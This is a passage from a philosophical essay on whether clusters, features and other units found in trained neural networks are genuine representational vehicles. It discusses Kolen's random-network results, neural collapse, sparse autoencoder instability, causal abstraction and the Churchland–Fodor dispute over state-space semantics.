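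Shea also used untrained networks against the unit-by-unit reading, which gives their units contents. Kolen's result threatens to turn this argument against clusters.

Shea can reply that clusters have content only if they explain correct answers to new inputs. An untrained network is right only by chance, so its clusters don't explain its correct answers.

A harder case for the reply is a network that keeps Kolen's random hidden weights and has only its output layer trained, to identify the grammar's current state. Kolen points out that one can always construct an output function that labels the existing clusters correctly. Suppose we train the output layer on some of the strings and then present a new string that ends in TX. The hidden state falls among those for earlier strings ending in TX, and the network correctly outputs "state 3". The new string shares a relevant property with the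 old ones and falls into their cluster because of it, so Shea's four conditions hold. The cluster now has content, even though training did not change the hidden weights.

I think the reply defends the claim that an untrained network represents nothing, but not the claim that training creates the vehicles. In this network, training gave a use to groups that already existed. A defender could say that a group of states becomes a vehicle only when later processing treats it as a group, so training the output layer does create one. That is reasonable, since we have seen that a difference between clusters may have no effect on later layers. But the output layer can only use distinctions that the random weights preserve, so learning selects among distinctions that were fixed in advance, which is close to the picture Shea wanted to avoid. His account of how new representations develop needs cases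 in which training the hidden layer produces new groups.

### Neural collapse

Image classifiers provide such cases. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven standard sets of images. They continued long after the networks had classified practically all the training images correctly, and measured the last hidden layer along the way. Four things happened together, which they named neural collapse:

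- The activation vectors for images of one class moved towards their average, until the differences within the class became negligible.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The output layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's answer became simply the class with the nearest average.

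For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1). With three classes the cosine is −0.5 and the angle is 120 degrees, the same as between the directions P, Q and R in the earlier example of superposition. With ten classes the cosine is about −0.11 and the angle is about 96 degrees.

The variation within classes fell during training, so we can attribute the tight clusters to training. These clusters are nearly an ideal case of Shea's radical version, in which all the vectors in a cluster are tokens of one type.

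The mean cosine between points is not enough to establish the geometry that collapse predicts. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) proves that if C points are equally far from their common average, the mean cosine between them, measured from that average, is always −1/(C − 1). For example, among the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), four pairs have a cosine of 0 and two have a cosine of −1. The mean is −1/3, as collapse predicts, even though the angles are unequal. A random network could therefore pass a test that checks only the mean. Papyan and colleagues avoid this problem because they also found that the angles became more nearly equal.

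Neural collapse has a drawback for Shea's purposes, because the clusters in the last hidden layer are just the output classes, not an intermediate category like vowels in NETtalk.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse* measured the clusters on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse did not carry over to test images in a standard classifier. It also reports that in several settings, more collapse on the training images went with worse test performance. A network can still classify a new image correctly if the image lands nearer to the average for its class than to any other class's average, so Shea's explanation may still hold. But a tight cluster of training samples isn't evidence that the network will handle new ones well.

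### Partial collapse in language models

A language model also classifies, in that it chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. But Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, explain why we should not expect full collapse. The vocabulary has far more tokens than a layer has units, some tokens are much more common than others, and training usually stops long before the error approaches zero. The same context can also have several correct continuations. In the children's stories they used, a comma follows "Once upon a time" in only about three-quarters of cases.

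They trained small language models of many sizes and found that variation within each next-token class, relative to the distance between classes, fell with model size and training. I would treat this trend with caution because their measure divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class averages. Doubling every activation therefore cuts the measure to a quarter without changing the shape of the clusters. They also report that the class averages grow in magnitude with model width and training time. Abrahao found that the same kind of measure had produced a spurious trend with size in an earlier version of the 2026 paper.

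Another of their results does not depend on scale in this way. They compared 21 models that were identical except for the order of their training data. Models whose answers more often matched the nearest class average tended to predict new text better, and this agreement accounted for about half the variation in performance. Cluster-like organisation therefore seems connected to success on new inputs, at least in this small architecture.

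Abrahao divides the variation in a late layer of 14 larger models into three shares that add up to 100%. Contexts that lead to the same next token account for 79–91% of it in all but one model. Differences between tokens in the same category account for 4–13%, and differences between ten broad categories for only 4–12%. (The exception, the largest GPT-2, has an unusual geometry.)

The variation within categories isn't just untidiness that more training would remove. Suppose "is" and "are" belong to one category. If every context that called for either word produced the same activation vector, the output layer would have to give the same odds each time, and the model could not choose the right verb. For two tokens, Abrahao proves that

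D ≥ 16 × q × (1 − q) × I / R²

D is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean, and q is the average probability of the first token when the choice is between these two. I is the information the context gives about which token to choose, measured in nats (a fair coin toss gives 0.69). R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' output weights. If q is 0.5, I is 0.6 and R is 2, D must be at least 0.6. The vectors can all be identical only if the context gives no information about which token to choose.

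Abrahao also followed the share for categories through training. In Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, the share starts at about 3%, rises sharply between steps 32 and 64, and peaks at 15–21% within the first 512 steps. It then falls to about 6% and partly recovers in four of the six model sizes studied. In a model from another family, OLMo-2, the share rises from 0.2% before training to 20% early on, and later settles near 11%.

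These figures are good evidence that training creates the categories, but the method favours that result. The categories come from clustering the final model, so a low share at the start shows that those groups were absent but doesn't rule out others. A check using parts of speech, which are defined independently of any clustering of the model, showed the same rise, fall and partial recovery in OLMo-2. So training makes at least some familiar linguistic categories more distinct.

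### Readable features in random models

The units of interpretability research face their own version of Kolen's challenge. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five conditions:

- the trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, keeping each weight matrix's mean and variance
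- the same, but with the trained vectors for input and output tokens left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each input token, so that the same word looked different every time.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature based on passages that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature.

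The smallest randomised models scored lower than their trained counterparts, but in the largest model the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The condition with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. Many features of an untrained network can therefore have good explanations.

Structure already in the text may be part of the reason. If an input vector is a sum of a few word features, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same features in new directions, and a sparse autoencoder can find them again. Heap and colleagues also found, in toy examples, that a random network with a nonlinear function can make its inputs look more like sums of a few features. They leave open which effect explains the results for full-sized models. Either way, a random feedforward network can have orderly internal states without Kolen's shrinking maps.

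Trained and randomised models differed in what their features responded to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. Scores tended to be low in randomised models, so the features mostly picked out one or a few tokens. In the trained model, scores rose in later layers. This suggests more abstract features, but the measure is crude, because the condition with inconsistent tokens also had high scores even though its features were close to meaningless.

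Other studies have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and a 2024 study in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that the method has found what a model has learned, not that the method misses it.

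In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a further doubt by randomising parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept the trained language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, its dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting points. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and worked as well for changing one fact about a subject without changing others.

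However, "close" here allowed the directions to turn by up to 37 degrees, which left these autoencoders room to learn a good deal. In a space of over 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, and a 37-degree turn is enough to give a dictionary item a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was at right angles to it at the start. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Random directions are surprisingly useful, but learned ones do better on that test.

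### Testing whether a type is learned

To show that training created a type, then, researchers need to apply the same procedure and inputs to an untrained version of the network, preferably with weights of the same size as the trained ones, because Kolen's maps show how much weight size affects clustering. They also need to check that the procedure doesn't find similar groups in data without the relevant structure. Abrahao generated random clouds of points with the same overall spread as a model's activations and applied a standard clustering method to both. The separation was only 1.1 to 1.75 times greater for the real activations.

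To follow up on Kolen's case, researchers can freeze the random hidden layer, train only the output layer, and test the network on new inputs. If it does as well as the fully trained network, the task didn't require any new hidden types. Training may have produced some anyway, so researchers should also check whether the same samples group differently before and after training. For example, if training on the Reber grammar moved strings ending in BT next to those ending in TS and SS, the network would have learned a grouping that the random one lacked.

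NETtalk would be a good test case. The three networks that shared its division into vowels and consonants had all been trained. English vowels often have consonants beside them, so averaging over many seven-letter windows might separate the two groups even in a random network. If an untrained NETtalk showed the same division, we could not attribute the division to learning. If the division appeared only after training, and a network with frozen hidden weights did worse on new words, Shea would have the kind of example he needs.

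## Do the types belong to the network itself?

A network's clusters may not belong to the network alone, even if training creates them, because the activation vectors that occur depend on the samples someone presents.

Philosophers often approach such questions by imagining an exact duplicate of something in different surroundings. A duplicate of a coin has the same mass as the original, so mass is an *intrinsic* property. The duplicate may not have the same value, because it could be a forgery. We can likewise ask whether a duplicate of a trained network would have the same types of representation.

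### Filling the gap

The hidden layer's vectors A (0.9, 0.1), B (0.8, 0.2), C (0.1, 0.9) and D (0.2, 0.8) form two clusters. Suppose the network outputs "yes" if H1 is greater than H2 and "no" otherwise, and that training changes the weights only after a wrong answer. Someone then adds four training samples, which produce the vectors (0.68, 0.32), (0.56, 0.44), (0.44, 0.56) and (0.32, 0.68). The network already gets them right, so its weights don't change.

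The gap between the two clusters used to be 0.85 wide. Now each vector is at most 0.17 from the next one in the row, and all eight form a single band. (Merging groups by their farthest members would still split the band somewhere, but it would split any row of evenly spaced points.)

A network trained on four samples and one trained on eight could therefore have identical weights and give the same answer to every possible input. Shea defines clusters by the training samples that a network gets right, so on his account only the network trained on four samples has two types of vehicle in this layer.

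We can't avoid this by using all possible inputs instead of the training samples. In the counting network for the staircase lamp, the hidden layer can only be in the states (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1), because each switch is either up or down. If we connect the same network to two sliders that can stop anywhere between 0 and 1, H1 can have any value from 0 to 2. H2 is H1 − 1, or zero if that is negative. The possible states now form an unbroken line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the gaps between the three states came from the switches.

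Some of the rival units depend less on samples. Polytope boundaries depend only on the weights, so duplicate networks share them. Duplicates also share attractors, which don't depend on the training samples once the weights are fixed. The problem mainly affects clusters and sparse autoencoder features, since both come from a collection of recorded activations.

### Three grades of externalism

Many philosophers accept that the *content* of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* mentions the standard example, in which Oscar lives on Earth and his double lives on a planet where a different substance, XYZ, takes the place of H₂O. Arguably, their thoughts about "water" refer to different substances but play the same role in explaining what they do. On the usual view, these thoughts have the same syntax and differ only in content.

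Shea's clusters disturb this picture, because they make the syntax itself depend on something outside the system. He therefore asks how far such a dependence, which philosophers call externalism, could go. He distinguishes three grades:

1. The internal items are the same in any surroundings, but outside factors determine which of them belong to the same type.
2. Outside factors also determine what the internal items are.
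3. The items themselves extend beyond the system.

In our example, on the weakest grade, the activation vectors exist regardless, but the samples determine whether A and (0.56, 0.44) belong to the same type. On the middle grade, the network's history would also determine whether we are sorting whole activation vectors, single units or patterns over several layers. On the strongest grade, one vehicle might consist of a hidden state together with the position of the switch on the wall.

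Shea accepts only the weakest grade for his clusters. An activation vector is the same item whoever trained the network, and the distance between two vectors is also internal to the network. Once the samples have shown where the clusters are, we can describe each type without mentioning the samples, for instance as the region within 0.2 of (0.85, 0.15). But a state space can be divided into regions of nearby points in indefinitely many ways, and each gives a true description of the mechanism. The training samples select the description that fits what the network has learned to do.

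The region around A and B exists in both duplicates, and later processing treats vectors in that region the same way in each. The duplicates differ only in whether their training gives us a reason to single out that region.

Even in an ordinary computer, we can't identify a vehicle by examining it alone. A wire at 2 volts can count as a 1 in one circuit and a 0 in another, so we have to look at the rest of the machine. For a trained network, Shea also looks outside the network, at the samples.

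Shea rejects the strongest grade because a vehicle is supposed to act as a unit. Someone who does a long sum on paper uses symbols outside the head, but each symbol is wholly on the paper and is read as one thing. Nobody has a clear model of how a mental process could act on a single symbol that is half in the head and half on the page. Where behaviour does depend on causes spread over brain, body and surroundings, Shea prefers to conclude that representations can't explain it.

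### Evolution and the observer

Thomas Bontley defends the middle grade. Some philosophers had argued that David Marr's theory of vision concerns only what is inside the head, because it picks out mental states by their syntax. Bontley replied in 1998 that syntax might depend on outside factors too. A syntactic description describes how a system is functionally organised, and Bontley understands functions historically, as what evolution selected the parts to do. An accidental duplicate of a visual system would have no such history and so, on this view, no syntax.

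Shea answers with the example of a heart. We can pick out a heart as a lump of flesh and then ask what it evolved to do. If syntax works in the same way, we use history only to sort items that we could have identified without it. He thinks this fits better with the reasons for believing in vehicles at all, since the occurrences of a state that always has the same effects should have something physical in common. Still, he does not claim to have ruled out Bontley's view.

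This caution seems right, because brains may not have an obvious equivalent of the lump of flesh. Shea himself describes the disagreement over whether brains represent things with single neurons, the timing of their firing, or activity across whole regions. Engineers have already divided an artificial network into units and layers, so it is natural to treat the activation vector as given. An argument based on such networks may not apply to brains.

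Kolen and Jordan Pollack made a more radical challenge in 1993, arguing that a system's apparent computational complexity depends on how someone observes it. For example, suppose the hand of a dial makes a quarter turn every second, from 12 to 3 to 6 to 9 and back to 12. An observer who records whether the hand is vertical or horizontal sees the two alternate, and can predict the sequence with a two-state model. An observer who records whether the hand points to 12 gets "yes, no, no, no", repeated, and needs a model with four states. Kolen and Pollack argued that the observer's choices can also change the kind of grammar a system seems to follow, so neither the grammar nor the number of states is an intrinsic property of the system.

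Shea can accept that the internal facts alone do not select one description. But his observer has less freedom than theirs, because the samples, the correct answers and the distances are fixed before anyone looks for clusters. The system may also contain an observer of its own. If the dial has a bell that rings at 12, the difference between 12 and the other positions affects what the mechanism does, whatever people record. In a network, the later layers have the same role as the bell. What they do excludes many descriptions that an outside observer could invent, but it doesn't restore a single correct one, since several sortings may be compatible with it.

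### Do clusters cause anything?

If the exact activations and the weights together determine the output, a cluster may seem to have no further role. Townsend raises one form of this worry, objecting that networks transform particular activation vectors, not regions.

Applied generally, the argument would imply that most ordinary causes have no effects. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that is trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet card. The card's scarlet color was enough to produce the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, so the card's redness is a better explanation. Similarly, the network that compares H1 with H2 still answers "yes" if we change A to B, but answers "no" if we change A to C. Its answer depends on the difference between the clusters, not the difference between A and B.

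This defence works only where later processing ignores the differences within a cluster. If the output is the number 2 × H1 − H2, it differs between A and B, and we need the exact vector to explain its value. Cluster membership could still explain why the output is positive. So whether a cluster plays a causal role depends partly on which aspect of the output we want to explain.

*The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* reaches a related conclusion in reply to Robert Rupert, who had proposed that the number of active vehicles can itself explain behaviour. For example, the more face representations are active in the brain area that responds to faces, the more likely a person is to report seeing a face. The paper objects that if only the number matters, the states must contribute through something they share. Their differences then play no part in the explanation, so they are many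 realizers of one vehicle. By this reasoning, states A and B count as two vehicles only if some process responds to them differently.

A difficulty remains for Shea in particular, because whether a cluster counts as a type depends on past samples, and those samples can affect what the network does now only through its present weights. He can reply that the present region produces the effects, and the history only explains why we count the region as a vehicle.

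A drawback of this reply is that the gap between the clusters no longer helps to explain any single answer, because the region around A and B has the same effects whether or not other training samples filled the space beside it. The gap still helps to explain the network's reliability. B is 0.42 from the line where the answer changes, so a small disturbance can't reverse its answer, whereas the vector (0.56, 0.44) is only 0.08 from that line. A network whose inputs leave a wide gap can therefore tolerate much noisier sensors than a duplicate whose inputs fill the gap.

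### Changing only the random start

Shea's definition of a type includes the samples, but a method of analysis is only supposed to find types that are already there. We can see how much the method contributes by changing it while keeping the network and the samples fixed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the small language model Pythia 160M. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the activations of one layer. They used the same eight billion tokens of text in the same order for both, and varied only the random starting weights.

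The same feature may be number 5 in one dictionary and number 9,000 in the other, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that paired features across the dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. A cosine of 0.7 allows the directions to differ by about 46 degrees, so the test is not especially strict. Only 42% of the features passed. In a larger autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

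The problem persisted with nine autoencoders, where about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer, often non-English words. A researcher with only one of the two dictionaries could not tell which features it lacked.

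Paulo and Belrose also found that runs agreed more when the autoencoders used a penalty on total strength, as in the loss function described earlier, than when they used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. This may help explain why some earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of random seed, though it compared only two seeds. Similar performance also does not imply similar features, a distinction that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes in its subtitle.

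Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. This is understandable because the loss function has many local minima, and training from different starting points leads to different minima.

### Changing only the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dictionary instead, training eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and made up of parts that cannot be divided further.

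The test for completeness was to add single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some features improved the rebuilt activations, which meant they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 had nothing close to it. Other features made the rebuilt activations worse, because the smaller dictionary already contained something similar, which was then counted twice.

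One test of whether features can be divided used a second autoencoder, trained on the dictionary items of the first. It had 2,304 features and rebuilt each item from about four of them. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. When a language model was given only descriptions of the parts, it picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the items, so much of what distinguished them remained unexplained.

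Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why *larger* dictionaries contain such compounds. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a dictionary with more room may have nine, one for each combination. The penalty on total strength encourages this. Suppose "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Using two dictionary items gives a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" item that points halfway between them rebuilds the same vector at a strength of 1.41. The compound therefore incurs a smaller penalty, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

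Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### What stays the same between runs

Later work found that some features reappear much more reliably than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about three-quarters of the other runs. Roughly half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the two studies used different models, places in the model and matching rules.

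Removing stable features also damaged the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency. Of the explanations of unstable features, 39% mentioned word fragments, compared with 11% for stable features.

Individually, the unstable features seldom reappeared, but together they occupied much the same part of the state space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Different sets of directions can describe the same space, just as two surveyors can map one field with grids turned at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen using artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time. They seldom found the same directions for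 the 20, but they recovered much of the structure those features shared.

In a case like this, the plane comes from the data, but the particular directions within it come from the analysis. Longer training doesn't make all the directions stable. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens.

Researchers have tried several ways to make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed duplicates, kept the ones most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and rebuilt the activations almost as well. They also list earlier proposals, such as tying dictionary items to typical examples in the data, forcing the features into a fixed order and training on text the model itself wrote.

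Stability between runs is a useful test, partly because it detects something that explanation scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although explanation scores could still be high, as Heap and colleagues had found. But stability between runs can't show that a feature belongs to the network, because all the runs use the same method. If a penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it may do so from every starting point. To show that the feature belongs to the network, one would also have to vary the dictionary size, the penalty and the text.

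A type can be real even if only one method reveals it. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and we can tell them apart only with a magnet, but the magnet did not create the difference. The problem with unstable features is that equally good runs of the *same* method produce different features, and nothing we know about the network favours one result over the others.

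### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

A researcher can also start with an algorithm the network might be using and look for the algorithm's variables in the hidden layers. *Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing such proposals. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if changes to its hidden states have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables.

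Suppose a network is given two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If the input is two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown, the algorithm answers "no". If we replace its result for the second pair with the result from another input, in which the second pair did match, its answer changes to "yes". To test the network, we take the part of the hidden state that is supposed to carry this result, copy it from the network's run on the other input into its run on the first, and see whether the network's answer also changes to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of many such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

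It is hard to say which part of the hidden state to transfer. Researchers usually train a mapping that expresses the activations in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and map the result back. If they allow only rotations of the state space, they are assuming that the variables lie along directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without this restriction.

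They proved that a suitable mapping then exists between any algorithm and any network, provided that five conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and every layer must have states that lead to each possible output. The network must also be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and the network and the algorithm must both solve the task. The proof relies on every input producing a distinct hidden state, which lets a complicated enough mapping identify the input from the state. The mapping can then do the computation that we wanted to find in the network, by working out the algorithm's variables itself and putting the network into a state that produces the required answer.

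Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the task with two pairs, flexible mappings reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Flexible mappings perfectly matched models with random weights to an algorithm whose only variable was the order in which the names appeared.

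The mapping also affected where a variable seemed to be. With rotations, accuracy on the task with two pairs fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which suggested that the algorithm's intermediate results were available mainly in earlier layers. With flexible mappings, the difference between layers disappeared. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that two models can agree under all the corresponding interventions without their agreement establishing where the detailed model represents each variable.

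In practice, however, "any algorithm" was an exaggeration. Another algorithm, which copied the first picture and then worked out the answer, stayed at about 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their mappings. More importantly, a mapping trained on one set of names failed when they tested it on another. A mapping that works only for the names it was trained on is unlikely to show how the model uses word order.

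### Implementing and explaining

The theorem revives an old argument by the philosopher John Searle, who suggested that, under some mapping, the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor. Philosophers mostly replied that the mapping must also match what the system *would* do if its states were different. The mappings of Sutter and colleagues meet that requirement on the inputs they cover, so they are harder to rule out than Searle's.

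Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the surprising conclusion that the system implements the algorithm if the mapping gives us full control over the system in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation is explanatory.

One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs. One internal item records whether the first pair matches, and another records the final answer. No item records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out, because the second pair matches exactly when the two items have the same value. Under this mapping, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares both pairs. But to change the result for the first pair without changing the result for the second, we have to alter both items at once. If the circuit has a vehicle for "the second pair matches", that vehicle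 is a way of operating on the circuit rather than a unit or a region of state space.

This goes well beyond Shea's clusters, which Geiger and colleagues discuss as sets of points in state space. They suggest that explanations work best when the vehicles are "native to how the system works", because otherwise we can't expect the algorithm to apply to new inputs. They see this as one reason to prefer linear mappings, although they expect some systems to need nonlinear ones.

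A linear mapping can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine an ordinary language model to which someone adds a unit that registers the gender of a sentence's subject. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. We can represent the state by two numbers, the activation of this idle unit and the model's own measure of whether the subject is singular or plural, and let the idle unit be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman":

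- "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), where −1 means singular, and the model continues with "is".
- "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), and the model again continues with "is".
- A mapping picks out the direction halfway between the two axes, (0.71, 0.71), as the supposed feature.
- Transferring the value along this direction from the second state to the first moves the first state to (0, 2). The number is now positive, so the model continues with "are".

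Gender doesn't determine whether the verb is plural, but the swap makes it look as if it does. It takes the gender difference from a unit that has no effect and carries it over to a direction that controls the verb. The model's ordinary behaviour would reveal the mistake in this example, since the model still writes "is" after "the woman". But the same kind of spurious feature also appeared in pretrained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition that used linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a variable.

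### What the explanation is for

Even after we fix the network, the samples and the method, we still have to decide what we want to explain. NETtalk's division into vowels and consonants helps explain which sounds it confuses, but not why it pronounces the letter *c* as "k" in one word and "s" in another.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis about a particular phenomenon and checking it against evidence from other levels. It cites a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding those individually selective for it. Looking only at selective neurons would have missed the information carried by the rest.

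Shea's reliance on training samples also depends partly on his purpose, which is to explain how a network succeeds at the task it has learned. The duplicates at the start of this section succeeded at different tasks. One had learned to respond to inputs of two distinct kinds, and the other to inputs that varied almost continuously. This makes it less strange to describe them differently, even though they are internally identical.

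Even so, a description has to do more than seem useful to someone. Geiger and colleagues point out that we usually want to predict what a system will do in untested cases, and such predictions can fail. Suppose we think a child compares pairs of faces and shapes by checking each pair for a match. She should then be able to do the same with arrows, once she can tell up from down. If she can't, we were wrong about what her internal states represent, or at least about how general those representations are. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues tested language models in a similar way in 2025. Variables located with linear mappings helped predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

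## Can two different networks share a representation?

The three trained versions of NETtalk had no matching units, but they all separated vowels from consonants. To justify saying that they represent vowels in the same way, we need a test of sameness that works for layers with different weights and perhaps different numbers of units. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed one, and his dispute about it with Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore led to a method of comparing networks that researchers still use in much the same form.

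### Positions along the axes

Churchland's state-space semantics treats a concept as a position in a space. In one of his illustrations, the dimensions of the space are features that affect how alike two faces look, such as nose width. Each face is a point, and closer points have more similar contents. At first, Churchland applied this to networks by treating each hidden unit as a dimension with its own meaning, which is the unit-by-unit reading again.

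In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore restate an objection to Churchland's theory from their 1992 book. Suppose two people agree about Nebraska, except that one believes it is a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space then has a dimension that the second's lacks, and the theory doesn't define how similar two concepts are when their spaces have different dimensions.

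The same happens with networks. Before comparing positions, we would have to know that a unit in one network means the same as a unit in the other, but the comparison was supposed to establish sameness of meaning. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, quotes their 1996 conclusion that identical networks would share contents, but that in practice no two networks are identical.

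Churchland could require only that the two networks' representations have similar contents, not the same content. Fodor and Lepore reply that similar contents can't replace identical ones. A zircon is similar to a diamond, but we can't predict what someone who wants a diamond will do by supposing that she wants something similar. Similarity is also not transitive, because things are similar in a particular respect, and that respect can change from one comparison to the next. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions.

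Shea reads Fodor and Lepore as arguing that similarity of content makes no sense unless contents can also be identical. He agrees, but points out that Churchland's theory makes identity rare but possible. Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would match perfectly. This answers the charge of incoherence but not the problem about diamonds, because it doesn't explain how two *different* networks could have exactly the same content.

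### Comparing distances instead

In 1998, Churchland changed his view and argued that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other meaningful points in the same space and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The number of units no longer matters on this view, because three points form a triangle whether the space has two dimensions or a thousand.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, had turned this idea into a measurement. They give two networks the same samples, calculate the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. In an example adapted from their paper, a network with one hidden unit represents samples A, B and C as 0, 50 and 110. A network with two hidden units represents them as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0).

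| Pair | One-unit network | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| B and C | 60 | 58 |
| A and C | 110 | 80 |

The correlation is 0.96. We could also compare only the order of the distances. Both networks have A and B closest together and A and C farthest apart, so the rankings match. If the one-unit network had C at 1,000 instead of 110, the rankings would still match, but the correlation would fall to 0.84.

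Townsend describes a formula that Churchland suggested. For each pair of points, it divides the difference between the two distances by their sum, then averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. This gives about 0.9 for the table. But multiplying all the activations in the two-unit network by ten would lower the result to about 0.2, although the triangle would keep its shape and the correlation would not change.

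### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tested their measure on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks the samples in four encodings, which we can think of as the senses of four species:

- *Real*: the light reflected at 12 wavelengths, as 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
- *Binary*: the same 12 measurements, each written as eight binary digits, for 96 inputs.
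- *Gaussian*: the same 12 measurements, each spread as a bump of activity over five units, for 60 inputs.
- *Sequential*: the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input for each digit. The list was in order of colour, so the number gave some indication of the answer.

In the first experiment, they trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding. Correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were all above 0.87. Networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian encodings correlated with one another at more than 0.8, and their correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

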